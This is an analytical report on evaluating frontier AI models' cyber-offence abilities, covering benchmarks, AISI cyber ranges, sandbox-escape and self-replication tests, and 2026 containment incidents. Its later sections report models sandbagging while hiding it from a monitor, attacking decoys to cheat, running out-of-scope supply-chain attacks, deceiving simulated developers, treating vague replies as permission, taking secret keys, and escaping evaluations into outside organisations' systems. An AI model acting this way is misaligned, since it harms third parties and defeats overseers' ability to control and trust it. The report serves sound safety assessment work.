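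### When the answers may be in the training data

Every test based on published flaws risks contamination, because the model may have read about the flaw, or even a working exploit, during training. A high score could then reflect memory as well as skill.

Lee and Brumley's random secrets make it harder for a model to succeed by copying an answer. None of the 429 submissions they found with fixed memory addresses earned credit, because the correct addresses changed between rounds. But a model could still remember the general method from a published account and adapt it. Lee and Brumley think their models relied on knowledge of techniques, much as human experts do, but they don't claim to have ruled out memorisation in every case.

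If a model remembers published accounts of a flaw, how much that matters depends on the assumption being tested. Criminals attacking unpatched machines can read the same accounts, so a model that remembers them is still a threat to anyone who is slow to patch. Memory helps much less with flaws that nobody has published.

The best remedy is to use flaws published after the model's training data ends. Cheng and colleagues did this with 12 exploits of smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency), all reported after 1 January 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 in simulation. Such a test is uncontaminated only until developers train new models on more recent data, so it has to be replaced regularly.

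### Searching real products with nothing planted

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that avoids published answers by attacking current products. The targets include phones, databases, routers and file-processing software, with their usual defences where the test environment allows. Irregular plants no flaws in them and does not tell the model where to look. (It also includes some old versions with known flaws, which it labels separately.)

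Each challenge specifies a system, a goal and a starting position, which includes the model's tools, information and budget. The goal might be to read a protected file from an app that has no special permissions. The model succeeds if it obtains a hidden value that the system reveals only once the model achieves the goal. The model may take any route, including one that Irregular never considered.

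This freedom makes scoring difficult. The designer of a planted flaw knows roughly how hard it is to find, but nobody knows how hard it is to break into a fully updated phone until somebody does it. Irregular therefore predicts each challenge's difficulty before any model tries it. It considers the programming language, how much of the code the model can read, how thoroughly people have already examined that code, how often flaws have turned up, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. For a phone, Irregular starts with the closest comparable software, such as a browser, and adjusts for the entry point, the goal and the phone's settings. It then rates the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite. After the runs, it compares its predictions with what the models did.

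Irregular also gives credit for partial progress, but does not count it as a solution. For example, a phone's browser should not be able to tell which other apps are installed, so Irregular can install an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past one of the browser's limits, even if it never reaches the goal.

To keep scores comparable, Irregular freezes the challenges, software versions, settings and scoring rules in a dated snapshot. But flaws in the frozen software may still become public, which makes the software easier to attack. Irregular therefore compares models only if they attempt the same snapshot at the same time. A June score can't be compared with a September score, so anyone who wants to measure a trend has to rerun the older model alongside the newer one.

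A high score on FrontierCyber is direct evidence that a model can search patiently for flaws in obscure code, which the effort of searching used to protect. It is weaker evidence that a model can attack a monitored network, because Irregular has not yet added challenges in which the model must avoid setting off alarms. Failures are also hard to interpret because some challenges may have no solution, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

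### What OpenAI found when it tested Astra

OpenAI used all of these designs except puzzles to assess GPT-6 Astra. The most widely quoted result was the model's score of 100% on ExploitBench, which it reached even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried.

The score means that Astra gained full control on each of the 41 tasks in at least one of five attempts, but not necessarily in all five. A model that succeeded in 60% of attempts would have about a 66% chance of getting the same perfect score.

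OpenAI also suspected contamination, and its system card gives an example. Astra received the description and patch for one flaw but failed to build an exploit from them. It then recalled a different published flaw that was also present in that old version of V8, exploited that instead, and received full credit. This skill would work against anyone still running the old version, but not against an up-to-date browser, whose makers have fixed both flaws.

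OpenAI responded with a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws, all disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI reported that Astra gained full control much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a secondary source, reports scores of 39.0% for Astra and 11.5% for Sol.

Contamination may not explain the whole drop from 100% to 39%, because the two scores probably measure different things. Since 39% of 20 flaws isn't a whole number, the newer score is probably an average over attempts. If Astra succeeded in 39% of attempts on every flaw, it would exploit about 92% of them at least once in five tries. Some flaws are harder than others, so the true figure would be lower. The newer flaws may also be harder on average. OpenAI could largely resolve the question by publishing both results under the same scoring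 rule.

Astra's lead over Sol is more reassuring about the test's validity than about the model's safety. Astra did more than three times as well as Sol on flaws too recent for Astra to have memorised. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws, although the task was only to exploit the ones it had been given.

Other tests gave similar results. SRE-Bench uses 19 privately written programs to test whether a model can work out how software functions without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks within four attempts, and Sol solved 68.7%. Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges modelled on components of OpenAI's internal systems, and all but one of the flaws in them were zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten challenges and Sol on one. OpenAI does not rely on these components alone for its security, but the result shows the risk of relying on a single layer of isolation.

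### The expert-led assessments

OpenAI's most direct evidence came from experts who had Astra work on widely used products. Astra had the source code, web access, common research tools and up to 64 subagents (additional copies of the agent that work on parts of the task). The experts supervised but offered no ideas.

In the browser test, Astra found several previously unknown flaws and combined them to break out of the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. This took 29 hours on the first, less protected build and another 12 hours on the official release. In the operating-system test, it found several previously unknown flaws and went from an ordinary account to full control of the machine within 12 hours.

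Astra combined multiple flaws in the operating-system test, according to OpenAI's September announcement, but according to the system card it found several and used one to complete the exploit. Either would be a working zero-day exploit, so the discrepancy has little effect on the conclusion.

A more serious gap is that OpenAI doesn't report how many products the experts tested or how many attempts they made. Two successes in two attempts would suggest that Astra can do this routinely, whereas two in forty would suggest an impressive but unreliable ability. Outsiders also cannot yet check the findings, because OpenAI has withheld the product names while the makers fix the flaws.

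### What Irregular found

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* provides a partial outside check. Working with OpenAI, Irregular ran Astra and Sol on the same FrontierCyber snapshot. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases. In one browser case, Irregular had switched off the sandbox, so the exploit alone would not have taken over an ordinary installation.

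| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The difficulty predictions do not look very accurate. Sol did about equally well in the first three bands, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The overall increase from 34 to 86 is therefore more informative than the results for any one band.

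The score of zero on Elite challenges is also limited evidence of inability, because there were only seven. A model that could solve 35% of such challenges would still fail all seven about 5% of the time.

A model may also score low because it is deliberately underperforming. OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, and OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such behaviour. Astra was following instructions in this experiment, and OpenAI does not report that it held back in its cyber tests. Still, the result is a reason to give Astra's successes more weight than its failures.

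### Comparing the evidence with the threshold

OpenAI's announcement did not specify which of its two conditions for Critical Astra had met, but most of its evidence concerns the zero-day condition. The table compares that evidence with each part of the wording:

| Wording | Most relevant evidence | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and develop | Astra both found and exploited flaws in OpenAI's and Irregular's tests | Yes |
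| Functional | The exploits achieved their goals on running systems | Yes, though their reliability is unknown |
| Zero-day | Astra found unknown flaws in several separate tests | Yes |
| All severity levels | Astra went from a web page to running commands on the computer | Yes, if reaching the most severe level is enough |
| Many | Successes on a browser, an operating system, phones, databases and sandbox components | Probably, if all of these count |
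| Hardened | The official browser release and a hardened operating system; no success on Irregular's "fully hardened" targets | For a few products |
| Real-world | Current, widely used products | Yes |
| Critical systems | Browsers, operating systems and databases, but no reported test on industrial or military systems | Only if general-purpose software counts |
| Without human intervention | One opening instruction, then a request to adapt the browser exploit | Nearly |

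Astra has to satisfy all these terms together. The evidence for "many" comes largely from targets that may not have been fully hardened, and the evidence for "hardened" comes largely from two products. OpenAI's results therefore show that Astra can build zero-day exploits for some hardened products, and they make it likely, but don't demonstrate, that it can do so for many.

Different budgets and different meanings of "hardened" may explain why Astra succeeded in OpenAI's tests but not on Irregular's hardest targets. OpenAI gave Astra dozens of subagents and more than a day to work on the browser. If Irregular gave it less, that could explain some of Astra's failures there. Publishing the budgets and configurations side by side would help distinguish these explanations.

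The designation seems reasonable. The browser exploit and the zero-days in Irregular's tests support it most strongly. The perfect ExploitBench score adds little, because that test supplies the flaw and the condition requires the model to find one. If OpenAI had waited for proof that Astra met every word of the condition, it would have had to test many more products while treating Astra as less dangerous than it probably was.

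The whole-attack condition requires different evidence. An attacker with one working exploit still has to get into a network, find out what is there and move between machines, and none of the software tests above measures whether a model can do all of that in sequence.

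## Testing whole attacks on simulated networks

Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model gets one try at each. If it completes each step 95% of the time, it finishes the attack about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 98% per step it finishes 52% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 72%. Differences in reliability that hardly show on single tasks can therefore greatly change a model's chance of finishing an attack.

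Results for two OpenAI models fit this pattern. On a set of short tasks taken from network attacks, Irregular measured average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But when AISI had both models attack a whole network, its Zero Energy range, Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol never did. The two tests differ in more than length, so the arithmetic can't fully explain the gap, but few people would have predicted the second result from the first.

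The arithmetic is also too simple. An agent can usually retry a failed step or look for a way around it, which raises its chances. Other features of a long attack lower them. Something learned on the second machine may become useful only on the ninth, so the agent has to recognise the information and find it again in a record that is by then millions of tokens long. The agent also has to decide what to try next. A model given a single task has much less to decide, because it already knows that there is something to find and roughly where.

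AI agents were clearly weak at long attacks in early 2025. That April, the security training company Hack The Box held a contest between AI and human teams. According to Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025), the AI teams solved 19 of the 20 easy challenges and matched 403 human teams on these one-step problems, but the humans did far better on the final multi-step challenges. Hack The Box itself gave this account while launching a product for testing AI agents.

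### How a range is built and scored

Engineers build a cyber range by connecting virtual machines (computers simulated in software) into a network like an organisation's, with accounts, files and links between departments. They put the agent on one machine, give it a goal and reset the whole network after each run.

Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that AISI moved from public competition puzzles to ranges partly because the puzzles represented defensive monitoring poorly. AISI's ranges mix several operating systems in realistic layouts. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, by the American security company SpecterOps, quotes a statement in which AISI credits the company with designing and building the ranges used in AISI's research on multi-step attacks.

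If the designers plant a route through the network, they can divide it into steps and count how many the agent completes. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent, with budgets of up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times the limit on its short tasks. It thinks recent models would probably get further with a larger budget, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the budget used.

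Testers also need evidence of each step from a source other than the model, which may mistakenly report success. Booz Allen bases its scores on network traffic, the machines' logs and an intrusion detection system, and ignores the model's reports.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to complete takeover, which AISI estimated would take people about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps. A real company would probably treat an intruder who got that far as a serious incident.

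A later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure Mythos Preview's improvement precisely, but it needn't have involved any new skill. If a model gets only one try at each step, finishing 3 times in 10 corresponds to 96.3% reliability per step, and finishing 6 times in 10 corresponds to 98.4%.

The later version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes this range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical equipment. A 30% success rate over seven steps corresponds to 84% reliability per step. The average step in Cooling Tower was therefore about ten times as likely to fail as one in The Last Ones, so the number of steps is a poor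 guide to a range's difficulty.

Both ranges were easy targets in other ways. AISI had planted a weak route and given the model access to the network at the start. The ranges had no defensive software and nobody monitoring them, and the model faced no consequences for actions that would normally set off an alarm. A model that finishes such a range has shown that it can carry out a long plan when a workable one is guaranteed to exist.

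### Zero Energy

AISI removed that guarantee in Zero Energy, a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security, the network has three separate sets of accounts and permissions, for the corporate, management and research divisions. Staff use single sign-on, administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, and the network signs or encrypts internal traffic. Endpoint protection software automatically looks for malicious activity on each machine.

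The agent starts on a machine with standard security-testing tools and a network connection, but no login for any of the company's accounts. Its goal is to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research division. To prove it has succeeded, it must recover a scrambled form of the password for the division's main administrator account. AISI gave the models only this objective and blocked internet access.

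SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The review found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which relies on another outlet's summary for this detail. The models' success shows that a network can satisfy competent reviewers and still contain a route that attackers can use. It does not show that the models outperformed human experts, because reviewing a design is much easier than attacking the finished network.

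| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem, which Mathur reports was unrelated to the model, cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run counted as a failure, the model would have solved 92% of its runs. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models cost roughly $10 or $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

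AISI was also struck by how the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. Their work drew on cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges, perhaps partly because a planted route gives a model less reason to do original research.

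AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. This forecast was more specific than AISI's time-horizon trend, and the people who made it knew every protection in the network, but they still underestimated the models.

### What the test conditions made easier

**The most important limitation is that nobody responded to the attack.** Zero Energy had endpoint protection but no security team, and neither people nor AI systems could intervene. An attack with a median time of 15.4 hours would give a well-staffed team plenty of time to act. According to Diario TI, the NCSC's Peter Haigh expects such attacks to be detectable, but detection helps only if defenders react in time.

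Evidence on whether the models could avoid detection is limited. In Irregular's short evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so Astra was hardly any better than Sol at hiding, although it was much better at breaking in. If an attack required an agent to pass three such tests in a row, with one try at each, an agent with a 52% success rate would pass all three only about 14% of the time. This suggests that having a security team watch for intruders is worthwhile, although short tasks may be a poor guide to how an agent behaves during a long intrusion.

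**The models started too far inside the network.** A misconfigured router in the range let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine, when they were supposed to break into the outward-facing machines first. They still had no login, but AISI accepts that they began from "assumed compromise", its term for a position that an intruder would normally have to gain.

The result is therefore very weak evidence about the network's outer defences. It also complicates the claim that the range had no planted route, because the builders had accidentally left part of one. But ordinary company networks contain mistakes too, and AISI's review had missed this one. Security testers often choose to start from inside a network, since a stolen password or one careless employee can give an attacker the same access.

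AISI disabled a group of Windows security features, including Credential Guard, because they worked badly with the range's virtual machines. Credential Guard protects login secrets on Windows computers, and the models' goal was to obtain one, so disabling it could matter a good deal. Credential Guard might have blocked the routes the models took, or the models might have found others. AISI could find out by repeating the test on equipment that supports the feature.

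**The patches were old.** The systems' patches dated from before September 2026, and AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the network was at least ten weeks behind. That is poor by the NCSC's standard of patching within hours, but many companies probably have similar delays.

Old patches can help a model by leaving flaws in place and by giving it a chance to use published accounts of those flaws. Such accounts seem unlikely to have helped GPT-6 Astra much, because its training data ended before June and it could not look anything up with the internet off. If the patches dated from shortly before September, the model would have had to discover for itself any flaw that later patches fixed.

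The network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that companies accumulate. AISI acknowledges that a network entirely on a company's own premises is now unusual, and that most organisations rely on cloud services to check who is logging in. The results may therefore not apply to those services. The effect of the network's size is harder to judge, because a larger network gives an agent more to search but also more forgotten machines to find.

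**The models' safeguards were off.** This doesn't affect whether the tests show what a model can do, but it matters for predicting who could carry out such an attack, because a member of the public would have to get past the safeguards first. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. But a whole attack needs many answers, and OpenAI also monitors accounts, so its safeguards are probably a bigger obstacle than this calculation suggests. They wouldn't stop someone who had an equally capable open-weight model.

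**The models only had to recover an administrator's password.** That password gives an attacker great power over a network, but the models did not have to steal a large amount of data, stay hidden for a month or damage anything. Each of these would have required more steps and given defenders more chances to notice the attack.

### How AISI and the NCSC read the result

AISI describes its findings as a lower bound on the models' capabilities, which it believes "likely exceed what we have shared". It says that better scaffolding, a larger budget, or a person steering the agent could improve their performance. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI also ran all its tests of GPT-6.2 Astra within four days, which left little time to learn how to get the best performance from it.

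The range itself is another reason to think the scores understate what the models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, so a more capable model would get the same score and differ only in time and cost.

The NCSC emphasises what the test left out. Haigh was cautious about hardened organisations in general and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, also saw no evidence in the result that a model could evade a capable security team.

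These readings are compatible because AISI is describing the model, while the NCSC is describing the organisations it might attack. Better tools would make the model more capable than the test showed, and a security team would make a real network harder to attack than the range. "Floor" is accurate for the network AISI tested but slightly too strong for the one it meant to build. With the router fixed and Credential Guard on, the models might not have solved all 12 runs, or might have taken longer.

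The same distinction affects OpenAI's whole-attack condition, which requires "end-to-end novel strategies" against hardened targets. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as Critical. The results are much better evidence for this condition than any test on a single piece of software. The models were given a goal but no method, and AISI's description of their experiments makes "novel" reasonable. "End-to-end" is the weakest part of the case, since the router error let the models skip the beginning of the attack. The network's design fits the word "hardened" better than its patching does.

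### Agents against professional testers

Ranges leave out the mess of a real network, so it is useful to test agents on real networks. The usual way to do this with people is a penetration test, in which an organisation pays professionals to try to break in and report what they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals and several agents test a large university network with about 8,000 machines in 12 sections. They describe the study as the first comprehensive comparison of its kind.

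The researchers tested six existing agents and their own new scaffold, ARTEMIS, which can create helper agents for parts of the job, write new instructions for them as the work proceeds, and sort the flaws they report. The agents had an advantage in working through the network systematically and pursuing several leads at once. Some versions of ARTEMIS also cost less, at $18 an hour compared with $60 for a professional.

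The agents reported more false positives (flaws that turned out not to be real) and struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface. How much a false positive matters depends on who is using the agent. A company that hires an AI tester has to pay someone to check each report, which reduces the saving. A criminal who follows a false lead loses only some computing time, unless the attempt sets off an alarm.

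Lin and colleagues published their study in December 2025, before Anthropic released Mythos Preview or OpenAI released Astra, so it is a poor guide to what current models can't do. Its figure for professional pay, $60 an hour, is still useful for comparison. A typical solution of Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, which would pay a professional for less than three hours. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish even The Last Ones, an easier range.

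A penetration test also differs from a real attack because the organisation has permitted it. Security staff who know about the test may ignore an alarm they would otherwise investigate. The university study is therefore best read as evidence about finding weaknesses in a real network. Testing whether agents can beat defenders requires defenders who are trying to stop them.

### Ranges with active defenders

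In April 2026, AISI was already planning to add defenders by simulating hardened networks with endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy included endpoint protection but no real-time incident response. The 23 successful runs suggest that automatic protection is not enough to stop these models when nobody acts on its warnings.

Other organisations have built parts of what such a test would need. Booz Allen records what its intrusion detection system detects while a model attacks a live test network. It uses these records to score how far the attacker got, not whether a defender would have stopped it. The same records could also show how noisy each model is and when a defender could first have reacted.

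Hack The Box's AI Range puts AI agents and human operators in the same simulated environments and is meant to test defence as well as attack. The company claims the range reproduces live, high-stakes conditions. But the contest it cites as evidence compared AI attackers with human attackers, so it doesn't measure how well an agent performs against a team trying to remove it from the network.

A range with defenders also needs a penalty for being noticed, or the agent has no reason to be careful. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and *q* the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out for good. An attacker who keeps trying until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

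**p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − q))**

An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts (*p* = 0.05) will get in eventually if failure has no consequences (*q* = 0). If each failure has a 50% chance of getting it shut out (*q* = 0.5), its overall chance of success drops to about 10%. Existing ranges estimate *p*, but the risk to a company with a good security team depends at least as much on *q*.

### The test still missing

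Mathur says the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Starting outside should show whether the models can get past the outer defences. A test of the whole attack would also need defences that respond during the attack and a reason for the agent to avoid detection. The table gives one possible design.

| | Zero Energy in 2026 | Missing test |
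|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Inside, because of the router error, with no login | On the internet, with no login and no inside access |
| Network | Small, on the company's premises, without users | Larger, with cloud logins, simulated staff at work and some old machines |
| Protections | Credential Guard off, patches at least ten weeks old for GPT-6.2 Astra | Recommended protections on, patches as recent as a real company's |
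| Response | Automatic endpoint protection | The same, plus a security team on its normal rota that doesn't know when an attack will start |
| Penalty for being noticed | None | The team can remove the agent and close the hole it used, which stays closed for later attempts |
| Goal | One administrator's password in scrambled form | Copy a chosen set of files out of the network before the team intervenes |

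The testers should tell the agent about the penalty. An agent that believes nobody is watching may choose the fastest method even if it knows a quieter one, so an agent that is noisy on existing ranges may still be capable of a quiet attack. The security team should also have ordinary work to do, including false alarms, because staff who expect an attack will investigate things they would normally ignore.

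The result would be much easier to interpret if the test were repeated with nobody responding to the agent, and again with skilled human attackers facing the same team. If the agent reaches its goal in nine of ten runs when nobody responds but in two of ten when the team does, the difference roughly measures what the team contributes. If the human attackers also succeed in two of ten, the agent is about as dangerous to that company as they are, at least per attempt, and the company has to worry about how many attempts it will face.

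People are the main expense. Twelve runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would last about 185 hours and cost about $2,000 for the model. Keeping three analysts on duty throughout would take roughly 550 hours of work, or $33,000 at $60 an hour, not counting the human attackers. A government institute or a leading AI developer could easily afford that. AI defenders would be cheaper and could respond at any hour, so a tester might reasonably run the attack against both kinds of team. If only the AI defenders react fast enough, better detection alone won't solve the problem for a company that relies on people to read its alarms.

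## Testing whether an agent stays inside its limits

A range with live defenders would show whether an agent can beat someone else's security. The people running the range also need security of their own, because the agent works on their machines, often with its safeguards off. Five kinds of control normally keep the agent within its limits. Isolation and network limits contain it. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, determine which accounts it can use, and permissions limit what it can do with those accounts. Stop conditions end the run, or bring in a person, when the agent does something it shouldn't.

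Testers need to know whether an agent could get past these controls and whether it would try. They test the first by telling the agent to escape and counting how often it succeeds. They test the second by giving it a different task, leaving an escape route within reach, and counting how often the agent takes it without being told to.

The chance that an agent escapes in any one run is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. An agent that tries once in 200 runs and succeeds in 40% of attempts escapes about twice in a thousand runs. Either number alone is misleading, because an agent that often tries and always fails will look safe until its developer releases a more skilful version.

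### Whether an agent could get out

A safer way to test whether an agent can break out of a sandbox is to put that sandbox inside a second one and hide a secret string of text between the two. Telling an agent to break out of its only sandbox would be reckless. With two, the agent can prove that it left the inner sandbox by reporting the string, while the outer sandbox still contains the agent.

In March 2026, AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench, which it describes as the first benchmark to evaluate systematically whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. It tests escapes from containers, a light form of isolation in which many programs share the core of one operating system. Scores apply only to the configurations tested, since a container with one careless setting is much easier to escape than a fully updated one with the recommended protections.

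GPT-6 Astra succeeded on ten of the 22 challenges in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one, which suggests how quickly a barrier can weaken. A real system would place several such barriers between an agent and the outside. If three layers each failed 45% of the time, independently, an agent would get through all three about 9% of the time. But layers often share software, so one flaw may open all of them.

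An agent can also learn a lot without leaving its sandbox. In April, AISI put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research. Isolation that restricts an agent's actions may therefore do little to stop it from gathering information, and an agent that knows its operator's name can more easily deceive that person.

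An agent that escapes its sandbox still stops if its operators switch off the model. To survive a shutdown, it would have to copy itself, which means obtaining computing power elsewhere, moving the model's parameters onto it, starting the copy and keeping it running.

AISI tests self-replication because an AI system might need it to evade human control. In its trends report, AISI found that success rates on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. It describes the tasks as simplified, and its evaluations normally allow a model ten attempts at each task.

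An agent that averages 60% on component tasks is much less than 60% likely to replicate. If it had to complete four of them in a row, with one try at each, it would succeed about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), and less often if one was much harder than the rest. At the 2023 rate of 5% per task, it would almost never have succeeded. The models in the report date from October 2025 or earlier, so the figures probably understate what current models can do.

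These tests measure what models do when instructed. At the time of the report, AISI had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to. According to Siddik, preliminary accounts of a later attack, in July 2026, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, describe agents whose command infrastructure moved itself between public services. This differs from copying a model's parameters, but it involves some of the same skill at staying in operation.

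### Whether it would try

OpenAI built its main test of propensity after that attack. It took the hardest exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym and planted a second copy of the answer as a decoy in the equipment around the test. Taking it would require a real attack, about as difficult as one of the easier ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI expected a well-behaved model to leave the decoy alone however many times it failed at the assigned task.

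Sol, at its highest reasoning effort and without its usual cyber safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs (OpenAI first announced 56%). Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned task in only 1.3% of runs.

If an agent makes no attacks in *n* runs, its true attack rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. OpenAI also reports that Astra "arguably attempted" to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on this test, which implies at least 400 runs. Astra's true attack rate under these conditions could therefore still be about 0.75%. OpenAI says it had not trained Astra on decoys like these, though its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

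AISI got quite different results from its test on supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The agent faces a hard cyber challenge that earlier attempts have failed to solve, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models write the response to every command, so nothing in the test connects to a real network.

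A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra also invented identities to deceive the simulated developers.

OpenAI's system card gives a lower figure from AISI's test, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Neither account explains the difference, which may come from different versions of the scenario or different ways of counting. The system card also reports what may be the most useful result, that attacks fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%, when AISI rewrote the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly.

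The table puts the two tests beside three others that OpenAI ran.

| Situation | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decoy beside a very hard exploit task | Attacking the decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| A simulated challenge with the internet apparently on | Completing a supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| An automatic reviewer blocks a command | Retrying it or going round the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
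| A warning or access error at work | Looking for a way round it | 64% | 19% |
| Past coding tasks at OpenAI, replayed | A serious unauthorised or harmful act, as judged by a monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

### How both results can be true of Astra

Astra did better than Sol on four of these tests and much worse on the fifth. How often a model breaks limits depends on the situation, so a single overall rate would hide this difference.

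Taking the decoy is plainly cheating, which OpenAI's training penalises, whereas in AISI's test the agent's job was to attack things and the instructions did not make clear where the job ended. OpenAI attributes most bad behaviour in coding work to eagerness to finish and a habit of assuming that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. A model with that habit would leave the decoy alone if it recognised the attack as cheating, attack the internet when nobody had mentioned it, and mostly stop once somebody had, which is roughly what Astra did.

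OpenAI and AISI also counted different things. OpenAI counted attacks on the decoy whether or not they worked, while AISI's headline figure includes only completed attacks and so depends partly on skill. If both models started an attack in 30% of runs, but Astra finished nearly all of its attacks and Sol finished one in five, they would score about 29% and 6%, close to the published figures, even with the same propensity to attack. Skill probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AISI also found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attack activities in general more often than the older models.

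Help Net Security reports that Astra often requested permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Requesting permission is a good habit, but it gives no protection if every request receives a vague approval.

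Astra also often considered whether the environment was a simulation, and AISI could not tell how much this affected its actions. If Astra attacked only what it correctly judged to be fake, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of a risk to real networks.

In a test closer to ordinary work, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, had each model produce the next turn with simulated tools, and used a monitor to flag bad behaviour. Astra received 34 serious flags and Sol 73. In one of Astra's flagged cases, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. At Astra's rate, a million such tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. Across all severity levels, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, which is a reason to keep passwords and keys out of an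 agent's reach even when its overall record is improving.

### What failed in the 2026 incidents

Several agents got past their limits in 2026 without anyone planning it. A barrier can fail because of a software flaw, a misconfiguration, or access that somebody had already granted. If a much less capable agent would also have got through, the control was probably poor rather than outpaced.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cyber evaluation and into Hugging Face's production systems, looking for secret information that would help them cheat. Siddik reports that the evaluation ran without OpenAI's production classifiers and allowed network access only to an internal service for fetching software packages. The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in that service, and a weaker agent would probably have stayed inside.

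This is therefore a capability crossing, because the control relied on nothing inside the environment being able to find a new flaw in the one permitted way out, and the agents found one. The control was also poorly designed, since so much depended on a single service. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident, but it had left them off to measure the models' full ability. Siddik marks the details as preliminary because they come from the organisations involved.

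On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cyber evaluations. It later found a fourth incident, from January. The same outside partner had built all the evaluations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Any agent that could load a web page could have got out, so the escapes show weak containment rather than the crossing of a capability threshold. Breaking through the organisations' own controls did take skill.

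The open connection made it possible for the models to attack strangers, but it doesn't explain why they did. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, saying the models seemed to believe that everything was simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation, because the models had plenty of evidence to the contrary and tended to interpret it in whatever way let them continue.

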